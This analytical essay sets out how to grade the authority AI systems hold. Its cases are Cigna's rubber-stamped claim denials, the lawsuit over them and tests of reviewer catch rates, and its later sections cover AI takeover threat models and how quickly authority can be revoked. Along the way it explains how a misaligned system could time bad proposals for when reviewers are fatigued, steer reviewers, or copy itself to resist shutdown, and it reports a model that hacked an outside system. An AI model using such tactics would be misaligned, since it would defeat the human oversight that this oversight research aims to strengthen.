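The doctors had little independent evidence. Former employees told ProPublica in 2023 that the doctors did not see patient records, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The doctors also had almost no time. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials, or a fifth of a second each. Because a doctor could sign a whole batch at once, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not necessarily mean that a doctor looked at each one. The doctors' medical training presumably qualified them to judge a vitamin D test, but they had no occasion to use it in this process.

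It is less clear whether the doctors could freely reject the software's proposals. Each month Cigna sent them a scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. That could discourage a doctor from stopping to read, although ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for doing so. According to the former doctors, the scorecards counted denials. For the fifth condition, the most useful number would be how many flagged claims doctors decided to pay after all, but nobody has published it. The case against Cigna would look much weaker if that number were 20,000 than if it were ten.

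Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX denials. He defended this by saying that reading every file would be an administrative hassle and require many more doctors. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

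#### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in a July press release that the process used simple code-matching software, with no AI or algorithm. Cigna said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and ran after patients had received their treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, that medical directors review those whose codes don't match, and that the company gives them no incentive to deny. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and receive payment automatically.

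If the 300,000 denials in two months were the other 6%, the software examined about 5 million claims in that time and paid about 4.7 million of them with no person involved. This estimate is rough because the 94% may refer to another period. A grader would record the payments as unreviewed action and the denials as human approval that looks nominal.

When a claim fails a clear test, a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to add, and Cigna says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, denies some mismatched claims administratively. That supports openly letting software refuse claims, but it doesn't make a doctor's signature a review. The refused vitamin D test for bone pain also shows what code matching can miss.

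The possibility of appeal does not fix the process either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In May 2023 a US House committee asked the company for documents. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, ProPublica reported. Those decisions are larger and follow a different process, so the 80% may not carry over, but it suggests why a low appeal rate does not prove that the denials were right.

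#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision that California law reserves for a licensed professional.

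The judge was ruling on whether the patients had a case to argue. Courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge allowed claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests.

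The judge dismissed all the claims for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how Cigna decides, and a denial could breach the plan even if a careful doctor would have made the same decision.

Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out of the case because they had no record to support their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy applied, and that Cigna had sent these three no such letter. They had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely tell from a denial how much review it received, so an outsider who wants to challenge a nominal approval depends on documents that the institution holds.

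In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds and again denied that PXDX is an algorithm. It admitted using PXDX to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides. Lawyers are sharing witness interviews with a second class action over PXDX, in Connecticut. In the filing, the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for November 30, 2027. If the documents include a count of flagged claims that doctors chose to pay, the trial could show how often a Cigna doctor's signature was more than a formality.

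## Scoring weak and nominal approval

Suppose tests show that a clerk stops four in ten of the bad refusals an AI system proposes. Her approval is more than a formality, but most bad refusals still reach patients. A grader could follow the written procedure and record human approval, treat every doubtful approval as unreviewed action, or measure and score the miss rate, which is the share of bad proposals she fails to stop.

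### Three scoring rules

Scoring by the formal procedure takes little effort, and two graders working from the same documents will usually agree. It also records a real power, since a clerk with the right to withhold approval could start using it tomorrow, perhaps after a newspaper story about wrongful refusals, without any change to the software.

This rule is weak because an institution can earn the grade by describing its procedure. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found this problem when it looked at AI tools in recruitment. Employers argued that human involvement was meaningful because hiring managers reviewed the software's scores and chose candidates by hand. But the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. For those candidates the score was in effect the decision, although the same written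 procedure covered everyone.

Scoring every doubtful approval as unreviewed puts the burden of proof on the institution, which holds the records. It also resembles the legal test in Britain. Under the regulator's updated guidance, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a decision still counts as "solely automated" if a person merely rubber-stamps an algorithm's recommendation. Suspicion also seems reasonable because the ICO (2026), in its impact assessment for the guidance, reports evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

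A law needs a yes-or-no answer, but a grader who records only yes or no loses information. If an insurer redesigned its queue and its clerks began stopping 45% of bad refusals instead of 5%, a suspicious grader might leave the grade unchanged. The insurer could also dismiss the clerks without worsening its grade.

Measuring the miss rate would show both changes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do AI research. It would count how many deliberately flawed proposals people override when a company reserves a decision for them, and how many planted flaws get past both the software and the human reviewers that monitor the agents.

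The drawback is that someone has to run the test. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that no AI company has run or published one for the people who review what its monitors flag. A test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. And a low miss rate doesn't show that a person holds any authority, because a second AI system could stop 89% of bad actions without anyone at the company seeing them. The miss rate should therefore supplement the formal level, not replace it.

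### Why the approval rate cannot do the job

Most offices already know their approval rate, so it is tempting to use that and skip the test. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the false-refusal rate, meaning the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. She refuses *bc* of all proposals correctly and (1 − *b*)*f* of them wrongly, which leaves

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

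An office can observe the left-hand side, but many combinations of *b*, *c* and *f* produce the same number. The table applies the formula to 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals stopped, of 10 | Good proposals refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect catch rate, *f* = 2.0% | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| *c* = 13.6%, *f* = 2.9% | 1.4 | 29 | 97% |
| *c* = 44%, *f* = 10% | 4.4 | 99 | 90% |

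Two of the reviewers approve 97% of proposals, but the perfect one catches every bad proposal and the other catches only 13.6%. That second reviewer, in the middle row, has the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers and a false-refusal rate chosen to make the totals match. The bottom row uses results from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. A reviewer with those rates would look much stricter than the perfect one, refusing over three times as many proposals, but would miss more than half of the bad ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

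The approval rate is more useful when the grader knows *b*, the share of proposals that are bad. Correct refusals can't outnumber all refusals, so the catch rate, the share of bad proposals refused, is at most (1 − approval rate) ÷ *b*. If an outside audit finds that 10% of proposals are bad and the clerk approves 97%, she catches at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the limit is above 100%, so the approval rate doesn't constrain her catch rate.

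Aghion and Tirole point out a further problem with counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate. Subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. A strict clerk may likewise have few refusals on record because developers have already trained the system to avoid what she refuses.

### The economics of rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects to propose. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same information with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but both dislike the extra work.

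An informed principal picks the project that is best for her. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. This is rational, because his favourite is worth something to her on average, while a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

The principal formally makes every decision. If *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, the principal's own judgement settles 10% of decisions and the subordinate's settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows anything and they do nothing.

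The model also explains why the principal doesn't study harder. Her gain from extra study is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* measures how well the subordinate's interests match hers, as the fraction of her best possible profit that she gets, on average, from his favourite project. With *e* = 0.9, the gain is 55% of that profit when *α* is 0.5, but only 14.5% when *α* is 0.95. A principal with an able and trustworthy subordinate therefore checks less. In the model she knows *α*, but a clerk has only an impression of it, and a misaligned system that had behaved well so far would give the clerk a false impression.

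A principal with many subordinates divides her attention among them, so *E* falls for each one. If *E* fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a subordinate would have real authority in 88% of decisions even if he worked no harder. In the model he does work harder, because he is more likely to get his way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with somewhat overloaded managers, because overload encourages their subordinates to take initiative. Urgency also leads to rubber-stamping, because a principal who loses money by waiting will cut her investigation short.

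Some of this applies poorly to AI systems. An insurer doesn't have to motivate its claims software by promising not to overrule it, so overloading a clerk reduces the insurer's control without the gain in motivation that justified the overload. In the model, an ignorant subordinate also admits his ignorance, because a random project could hurt him too, but a language model may write a confident proposal without having the facts. The model's principal also learns either everything or nothing, while a clerk who skims half the file will notice some errors and miss others.

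The most important mismatch is the assumption that rubber-stamping is beneficial on average. A misaligned system's preferred proposals might do harm on average, in which case approving them unread would be worse than refusing them all. *Behavioural feasible set* cites later work by Dessein (2002), which found that delegation is efficient only when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Aghion and Tirole consider projects that would lose the principal money. Even when she is uninformed, she can then use her right to refuse by accepting a proposal only if it comes with proof she can verify that rules out the losing projects. A clerk with no time to read files could likewise reject any proposed refusal that arrives without the doctor's original note.

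### Ten bad proposals in a row

A weak approval can still matter when there are many bad proposals. Suppose a fault in the system produces ten wrongful refusals, and the clerk catches each one independently with probability 13.6%. The chance that she misses all ten is 0.864^10, or 23%. That chance would be 60% if her catch rate were 5%, and 0.3% if it were 44%. If nobody reviews the refusals, all ten go through. So even a clerk who misses 86% of wrongful refusals will probably stop at least one of the ten, which could lead someone to find the fault.

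A reviewer's approval is an effective check only if she acts on what she notices. In *EduPanel*, the experts often marked a planted error as wrong but left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A grader should therefore count the proposals that a reviewer stopped, and record separately whether anyone looked for similar proposals.

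The 23% figure also assumes that catches are independent, which they may not be. Anthropic's experiment did not determine whether a few testers catch everything and the rest catch nothing. If they do, the chance of all ten proposals passing a single randomly chosen tester would be 86%. Any difference in skill between reviewers raises the chance above 23% when one person reviews the whole series.

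The proposals may also share a mistake. A clerk who doesn't know that bone pain can justify a vitamin D test will miss the same mistake in ten proposals. Approval fatigue also makes later misses more likely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research that found the same effect with repeated warnings. A second reviewer helps less than it seems if both reviewers consult the same incorrect reference material, a danger Gan and Gan (2026) describe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

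A planted test measures the average catch rate over the planted cases, but a system that can choose when to submit bad proposals can wait for the lowest catch rate it can find. If the system held its ten bad refusals until the clerk had answered 50 other requests, and her catch rate had fallen to 5% as it did among Anthropic's testers, timing alone would raise its chance of getting all ten through from 23% to 60%.

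Aghion and Tirole describe a version of this among people in their discussion of urgency. A subordinate whose project is bad for the principal may gain by proposing it late, because the principal then has less time to investigate. They add that a principal who understands this could treat lateness as a warning sign and look more closely. An insurer could likewise give extra review to refusals that arrive at the end of a shift.

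The system may also influence the reviewer directly. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the figure isn't a miss rate. But a test that plants errors without a persuasive case for them would not detect such steering.

### What a person adds to an automated check

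When an institution already has an automated check, the grader needs to know how many bad proposals a person would stop that the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Multiplying the separate miss rates would have underestimated how many commands got past both people and the check. If the two had caught commands independently, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 16. They stopped six, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the check also stopped. People and the check tend to miss the same commands, so a grader has to test people on the commands that the check allows.

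This calculation assumes that people would review commands as they did without the software check, but they might relax if they knew that software had looked first. Their job would also become more monotonous. If 1% of commands were dangerous and the check removed 89% of those, reviewers would see about one dangerous command in every 900.

Organisations still have a reason to keep people in practice, because the automated check may fail. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much to spend on its reviewers' skills. In their simulation, the organisation with the best automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first goes down. The organisation with the worst checker catches 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first goes down. A better checker makes human skill less valuable from day to day, so the organisation lets that skill lapse.

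Those figures come from a model, but Gan and Gan also cite an observational study of colonoscopies. After centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before. Changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. An insurer that counts on its clerks as a fallback should test them with the automated check both on and off, and report both results.

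### Estimating a catch rate with planted cases

Planted tests are routine in some other fields. Pistillo and colleagues cite American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the testers know but don't disclose. *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the ICO, a British regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The test results also have to be collected. GAO (2016), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that airports had failed to submit screening-test results to the national database in every year it examined, which limited what the government could learn from them.

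The estimated catch rate is the number of planted errors that the clerk stops divided by the number planted. For a test with *n* planted cases, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

This approximation works poorly for small tests, so the table uses Wilson's method, a standard correction, to calculate the 95% interval around the measured rate.

| Planted cases | Interval if she stops 10% | Interval if she stops 50% |
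|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 45% to 55% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a careful clerk from one who approves everything, but not for much finer distinctions. About 100 give a usable interval of plus or minus ten percentage points. If planted errors must be as rare as real ones, collecting 100 takes time. A clerk who handles 240 refusals a month, 1% of them planted, would need three and a half years to see that many. Ten such clerks would together see 100 in about four months, but the result would describe the office as a whole, and one clerk who never catches anything could go unnoticed.

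The test also needs good proposals, to measure the false-refusal rate. Gan and Gan recommend combining the two rates in a measure called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), which comes from research on how people detect faint signals:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-refusal rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A clerk who refuses at random has a *d′* of zero however often she refuses. The experts who checked the teaching-video ratings score about 1.1, and someone who catches 50% of errors while refusing 5% of good proposals scores 1.6. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 bad and 100 good cases would measure the score of 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of good cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16, because false refusals are rare and take many good cases to measure.

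Pistillo and colleagues think planted tests probably overstate how much people catch in real work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Suppose the clerk recognises 30% of the planted cases as tests, perhaps from an old date, and stops them all, but catches only 10% of the rest. Her measured catch rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, almost four times her real rate of 10%.

The grader can reduce this by asking clerks afterwards which cases they took for tests and leaving those out. The grader can also compare the results with real errors found later through appeals or audits. If a clerk stops 40% of planted errors but an audit finds that she stopped only 10% of real ones, the grader should use the 10% figure.

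### A scoring rule

The most useful score keeps "human approval" on record as the formal level and adds the miss rate with its interval. The grade then depends on the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate:

- At 50% or more, the decision counts as human approval.
- From 10% up to 50%, it counts as weak approval.
- Below 10%, it counts as nominal approval, and the grader scores it as unreviewed action.

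An approval that nobody has tested in the past year also counts as unreviewed, but is labelled "untested" to distinguish it from one that failed testing. The catch rate must always be clearly higher than the false-refusal rate, because otherwise the clerk may be refusing at random.

The cut-offs are conventions, chosen with repeated proposals in mind. If catches are independent, a reviewer with a 50% catch rate misses ten bad proposals in a row about once in 1,000 tries, and a reviewer with a 10% catch rate does so about once in three. Using the lower end of the interval gives the institution a reason to run a proper test. Its clerks' review would qualify as human approval if they stopped at least 15 of 20 planted errors, or 60 of 100. Approval by Anthropic's testers, with an interval of 11.6% to 15.8%, would count as weak. If the 5% rate for late requests is right, approvals after 50 or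 more requests would be nominal.

A grader who prefers not to use cut-offs could report the miss rate alone. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, goes further and treats an AI system's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The weight sets how far the final decision follows the system's recommendation rather than an independent one. This suits an investment fund, which can average the two recommendations, better than an insurer's claims office, which must either pay or refuse a claim.

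Suppose a claims office plants 100 wrongful refusals among the cases its ten clerks review, and the clerks stop 40. The catch rate is 40%, with an interval of 31% to 50%. The clerks then say they recognised ten of those 40 as tests. Excluding those ten, they stopped 30 of 90, or 33%, with an interval of 24% to 44%. The grade is weak approval, and the miss rate is 67%.

That applies only to refusals that a clerk answers. If a fifth of refusals go out because nobody answered in time, and those are as likely to be wrong as the rest, the office stops 0.8 × 33% = 27% of its bad refusals. The grader would report weak approval for four fifths of refusals, unreviewed action for one fifth, and an overall miss rate of 73%, with a range of 65% to 80%. That range accounts only for chance variation in the test. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the true miss rate could be above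 80%, and planting more errors of the same kind would not reveal it.

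## Which levels improve an AI system's strategic starting position

A miss rate of 73% is bad for patients, but it gives the AI system little power over the insurer, let alone the world. Someone worried about catastrophic risk wants to know whether the authority the system holds would help a misaligned system in a contest for power with humans. People who study that risk disagree about which kinds of authority would help.

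### Control that needs no human cooperation

Unreviewed action seems to improve an AI system's starting position most, because a system that already runs something doesn't have to get people to cooperate. Much of this argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which lists ways a misaligned system could gain power. Other things equal, Carlsmith expects such a system to find automated factories, laboratories, weapons and power grids much easier to control than ones that need human labour. To use human labour, it would have to pay people, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them.

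Carlsmith mentions starting position only as a factor in how much money a system could control, but the reasoning extends to other things. Suppose the insurer's system is misaligned and tries to move $400 to its own account. If it only writes memos, it has to convince the clerk that a false bill is genuine and then wait for her to pay it. Under human approval, it has to get the false bill past her among the day's 400 payments. If it can pay bills under $500 without review, it can pay the false bill itself.

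The sums are small, however. If 1,000 insurers each let such a system pay out up to $20,000 a day, the systems could divert at most $7.3 billion in a year, even if they all cooperated and nobody noticed. Carlsmith counts power-seeking as high-impact when it does more than about $1 trillion of damage in total. Stolen money and damage aren't the same thing, but the comparison shows how far authority over claims is from the kind of control he worries about. Unreviewed action over a data centre or a fleet of armed drones would give a system a much better strategic starting position than unreviewed action over any number of blood tests. A grader therefore has to record what a system controls as well as its level of authority.

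### Influence that people lose while keeping their rights

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. If this is right, advice and approval may matter nearly as much as unreviewed action.

They argue that economies and governments serve people because people steer them. People do this on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and governments need their labour. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work more cheaply, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen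 to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to competitors that hand AI more control over investment, supply chains and other resources. Even managers who see the danger may have to hand over control to stay in business. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to return that work to humans.

Suppose every insurer keeps a clerk to approve refusals and a board to approve budgets, but the clerks and boards all follow AI systems that compare costs better than they can. Nobody has lost a formal right, but the systems' recommendations now shape the whole industry. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild form of this as relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy through shares or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The economy could grow strongly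 throughout, which would make people's loss of influence easy to miss.

Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electricity, tractors and computers, which gives some reason to doubt the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all mental work. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument a forecast about future AI, which a survey of insurers' approval rules can't confirm.

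The process can happen without a misaligned system planning it, but it would help one that appeared later, because people who had stopped making decisions would have less skill and economic leverage to resist.

### Staff who could refuse an order

The people who carry out an institution's orders can also refuse them, which is a check that no approval policy mentions. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. AI that could replace those people might obey a single leader. In one of their scenarios, a government in a crisis buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots could then carry out some illegal orders.

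Replacing staff with obedient AI systems can have a large effect even if each person rarely refuses orders. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%, compared with 100% if obedient AI systems replace them.

A grader could easily miss this change. The leader approves each order before the systems act on it, and may do so carefully, so the arrangement counts as human approval both before and after the officers leave. The grade depends on whether someone examined the action. It doesn't measure how many people could have refused it, and protection against a coup depends on that number.

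Forethought is mainly concerned with humans who seize power using AI that does what they want. But the plotters might be wrong about whose aims the AI serves. Forethought suggests that their coup could then succeed for a while, until the misaligned systems took power from them. Those systems would start with an army and a civil service from which humans had already removed people who might object.

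The scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can do soldiers' work. Forethought also expects public scrutiny and pressure for military systems to obey the law. Its remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

### Systems that could get access for themselves

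An older line of thought, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the authority grades an institution assigns to AI look almost irrelevant. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gives a critic's summary of it, in which a single project builds an AI that goes through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI speeds up its own development. The AI then has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

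Such a system could get whatever access it lacked, so it might gain only a few days by starting out running the whole claims office rather than writing memos.

There have already been smaller cases of AI systems reaching things that nobody gave them. In the summer of 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's website. The model could reach the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its setup. The case supports both sides, since the model went beyond what anyone had authorised but needed an accidental opening to do it.

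Critics of the older picture say that many projects will improve together, so no single one can get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo answers that a project doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose outsiders publish 100 inventions a month, the leading AI project makes 12 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival keeps 10 secret. Both projects can also use the published inventions, so after a year the leader is still ahead, with 1,344 usable inventions to its rival's 1,320, even though the outsiders have invented about eight times as much as the leader.

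In this example the lead is under 2%, which is unlikely to be enough to conquer anything. Kokotajlo adds that each invention would speed up the search for the next, so the gap could widen quickly. To estimate how large a lead would be enough, he uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. By his estimate, Germany in 1939 would have had a rating about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, so a lead of around 30 years could have been enough to take over the world during the industrial era. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent, and at 100 times the speed, so would a lead of less than four months.

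Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% probability that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in a world where progress was that fast but fairly smooth. He says he is not a historian and presents the analogy as one argument among many. Leaked secrets or coalitions of rivals could prevent such an advantage. On leaks, he replies that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb.

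### The case against expecting a seizure of power

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AI systems will take over violently while people still widely see humans as in charge. Power among people, companies and countries is usually spread out, and it is rare for any one of them to hold more than 80% of it. Barnett expects power among AI systems to be spread out too, because competing projects will produce systems with different aims. He also expects the systems' ability to act as one to grow gradually, giving people time to notice.

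Barnett thinks that even an AI system that could defeat humans might prefer to bargain. Fighting wastes resources and can fail, and if humans are too weak to be a threat, there is little to gain from defeating them. In his view, AI systems would trade and compromise under laws that evolved from today's, and people could keep a lot of property while becoming relatively powerless. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

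Bargaining is most attractive to a system that expects its position to last. A system might do better to act at once if it is about to lose its advantage because its developer plans to replace it or oversight is improving. The losses from a war also matter less if the winner gets everything afterwards. Barnett's argument gives reasons to expect fewer violent attempts, but it depends on institutions offering AI systems something worth waiting for.

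In both Barnett's peaceful future and the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people may be rich but no longer in control. Barnett thinks this would be tolerable, or at least something for wiser successors to handle, while Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. If either is right about how events unfold, a grader should care more about authority that AI systems acquire legally and keep, including through advice, than about what a system could seize in a week.

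### Taking authority back

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation does not by itself disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. At any level of authority, then, the main question is whether people can withdraw that authority in time.

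Revocation time is how long it takes to withdraw an AI system's authority and have the work done another way. At the claims office, an engineer might disable the system's login in ten minutes, but the office would then have 400 payments a day to read and one clerk who can read 150. It would need about two more clerks, and if hiring and training them takes six weeks, the revocation time is six weeks.

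The replacement period starts only when someone gives the order. Before that, someone has to notice the problem and persuade a manager to act. A misaligned system could use the time both before and after the order. A long replacement period also delays the order itself, because a manager who expects six weeks of angry patients will want strong evidence before switching anything off.

#### Nineteen days without two models

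A US government order in June 2026 was an unplanned test of withdrawing AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 ordered the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the letter and that the models were Anthropic's most advanced.

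By the next day, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought this was a poor reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but obeyed. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

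The episode shows that a government can take a widely used model away from everyone within about a day if the developer complies and controls the servers the model runs on. It shows almost nothing about the rest of revocation time, including how long it takes to replace the model's work. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so users could switch to one of those or to a competitor's product, but there is no good data on how many did, how much work users postponed, or whether anything important stopped.

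Nobody has reported that either model resisted, so the case also can't show how a shutdown would go if the system had prepared for it. Carlsmith notes that an AI system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be very hard to remove. Cancelling the insurer's login would not affect those copies.

#### Thirty-five seconds

Developers can stop some of their own work even faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on how it handles models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report about it, says OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

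Thirty-five seconds is short enough to stop most plans that have only just begun. But if a problem goes unnoticed for a week, the last 35 seconds add less than 0.01% to the time the system has had. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a detection problem at OpenAI earlier the same year, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed new kinds of failure, which staff saw only once they were using the model. OpenAI could stop the model quickly once it knew about the failures, and it paused access.

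The 35-second figure is for research jobs on computers that OpenAI runs. A claims office that buys a finished model depends on its own staff to notice trouble, and it has to keep processing patients' claims after the model stops.

#### Chinese models in American companies

Withdrawal is slower when companies have built a model into their products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairmen compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to replace it.

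Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, interprets the report as a warning that removing Chinese models would take several years. In the foreword, the chairmen write that removing such foreign technology takes years once it is deeply embedded, but that replacing an AI model "can take months of work". They add that tracing where copies of a model have gone is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Removal may take years for the whole country, where nobody has a list of the models in use, but months for a single company that knows which models it runs.

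IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash gave investigators more exact estimates. It said it would need six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Because revocation times can vary this much within one company, a grader should record the time for each kind of decision.

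Another company in the investigation, Anysphere, sells a coding product built on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the model. Until then, a customer who had decided to stop using Moonshot's models would not have known that this product contained one. The committees propose that sellers list the models in a product. A grader would need such a list to estimate revocation time.

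Open weights also change who can order a shutdown. One letter was enough to get Fable 5 switched off, but a letter to Moonshot or Alibaba couldn't do the same for copies of their models on American servers. Each company running a copy would have to switch it off itself. This makes individual companies less dependent on the developer, but it also makes a faulty model harder to withdraw everywhere at once. The chairmen are worried about Chinese influence, not about models with plans of their own, though such models would be similarly hard to remove.

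### After people become suspicious

The levels differ most once people think a system is working against them. Its advice loses almost all its value immediately, because the clerk can stop reading the memos. When payments need her approval, she can refuse everything in the queue, though the backlog will grow. Unreviewed payments continue until someone cuts the system's access, so in an open conflict, unreviewed authority is worth whatever the system can do before then.

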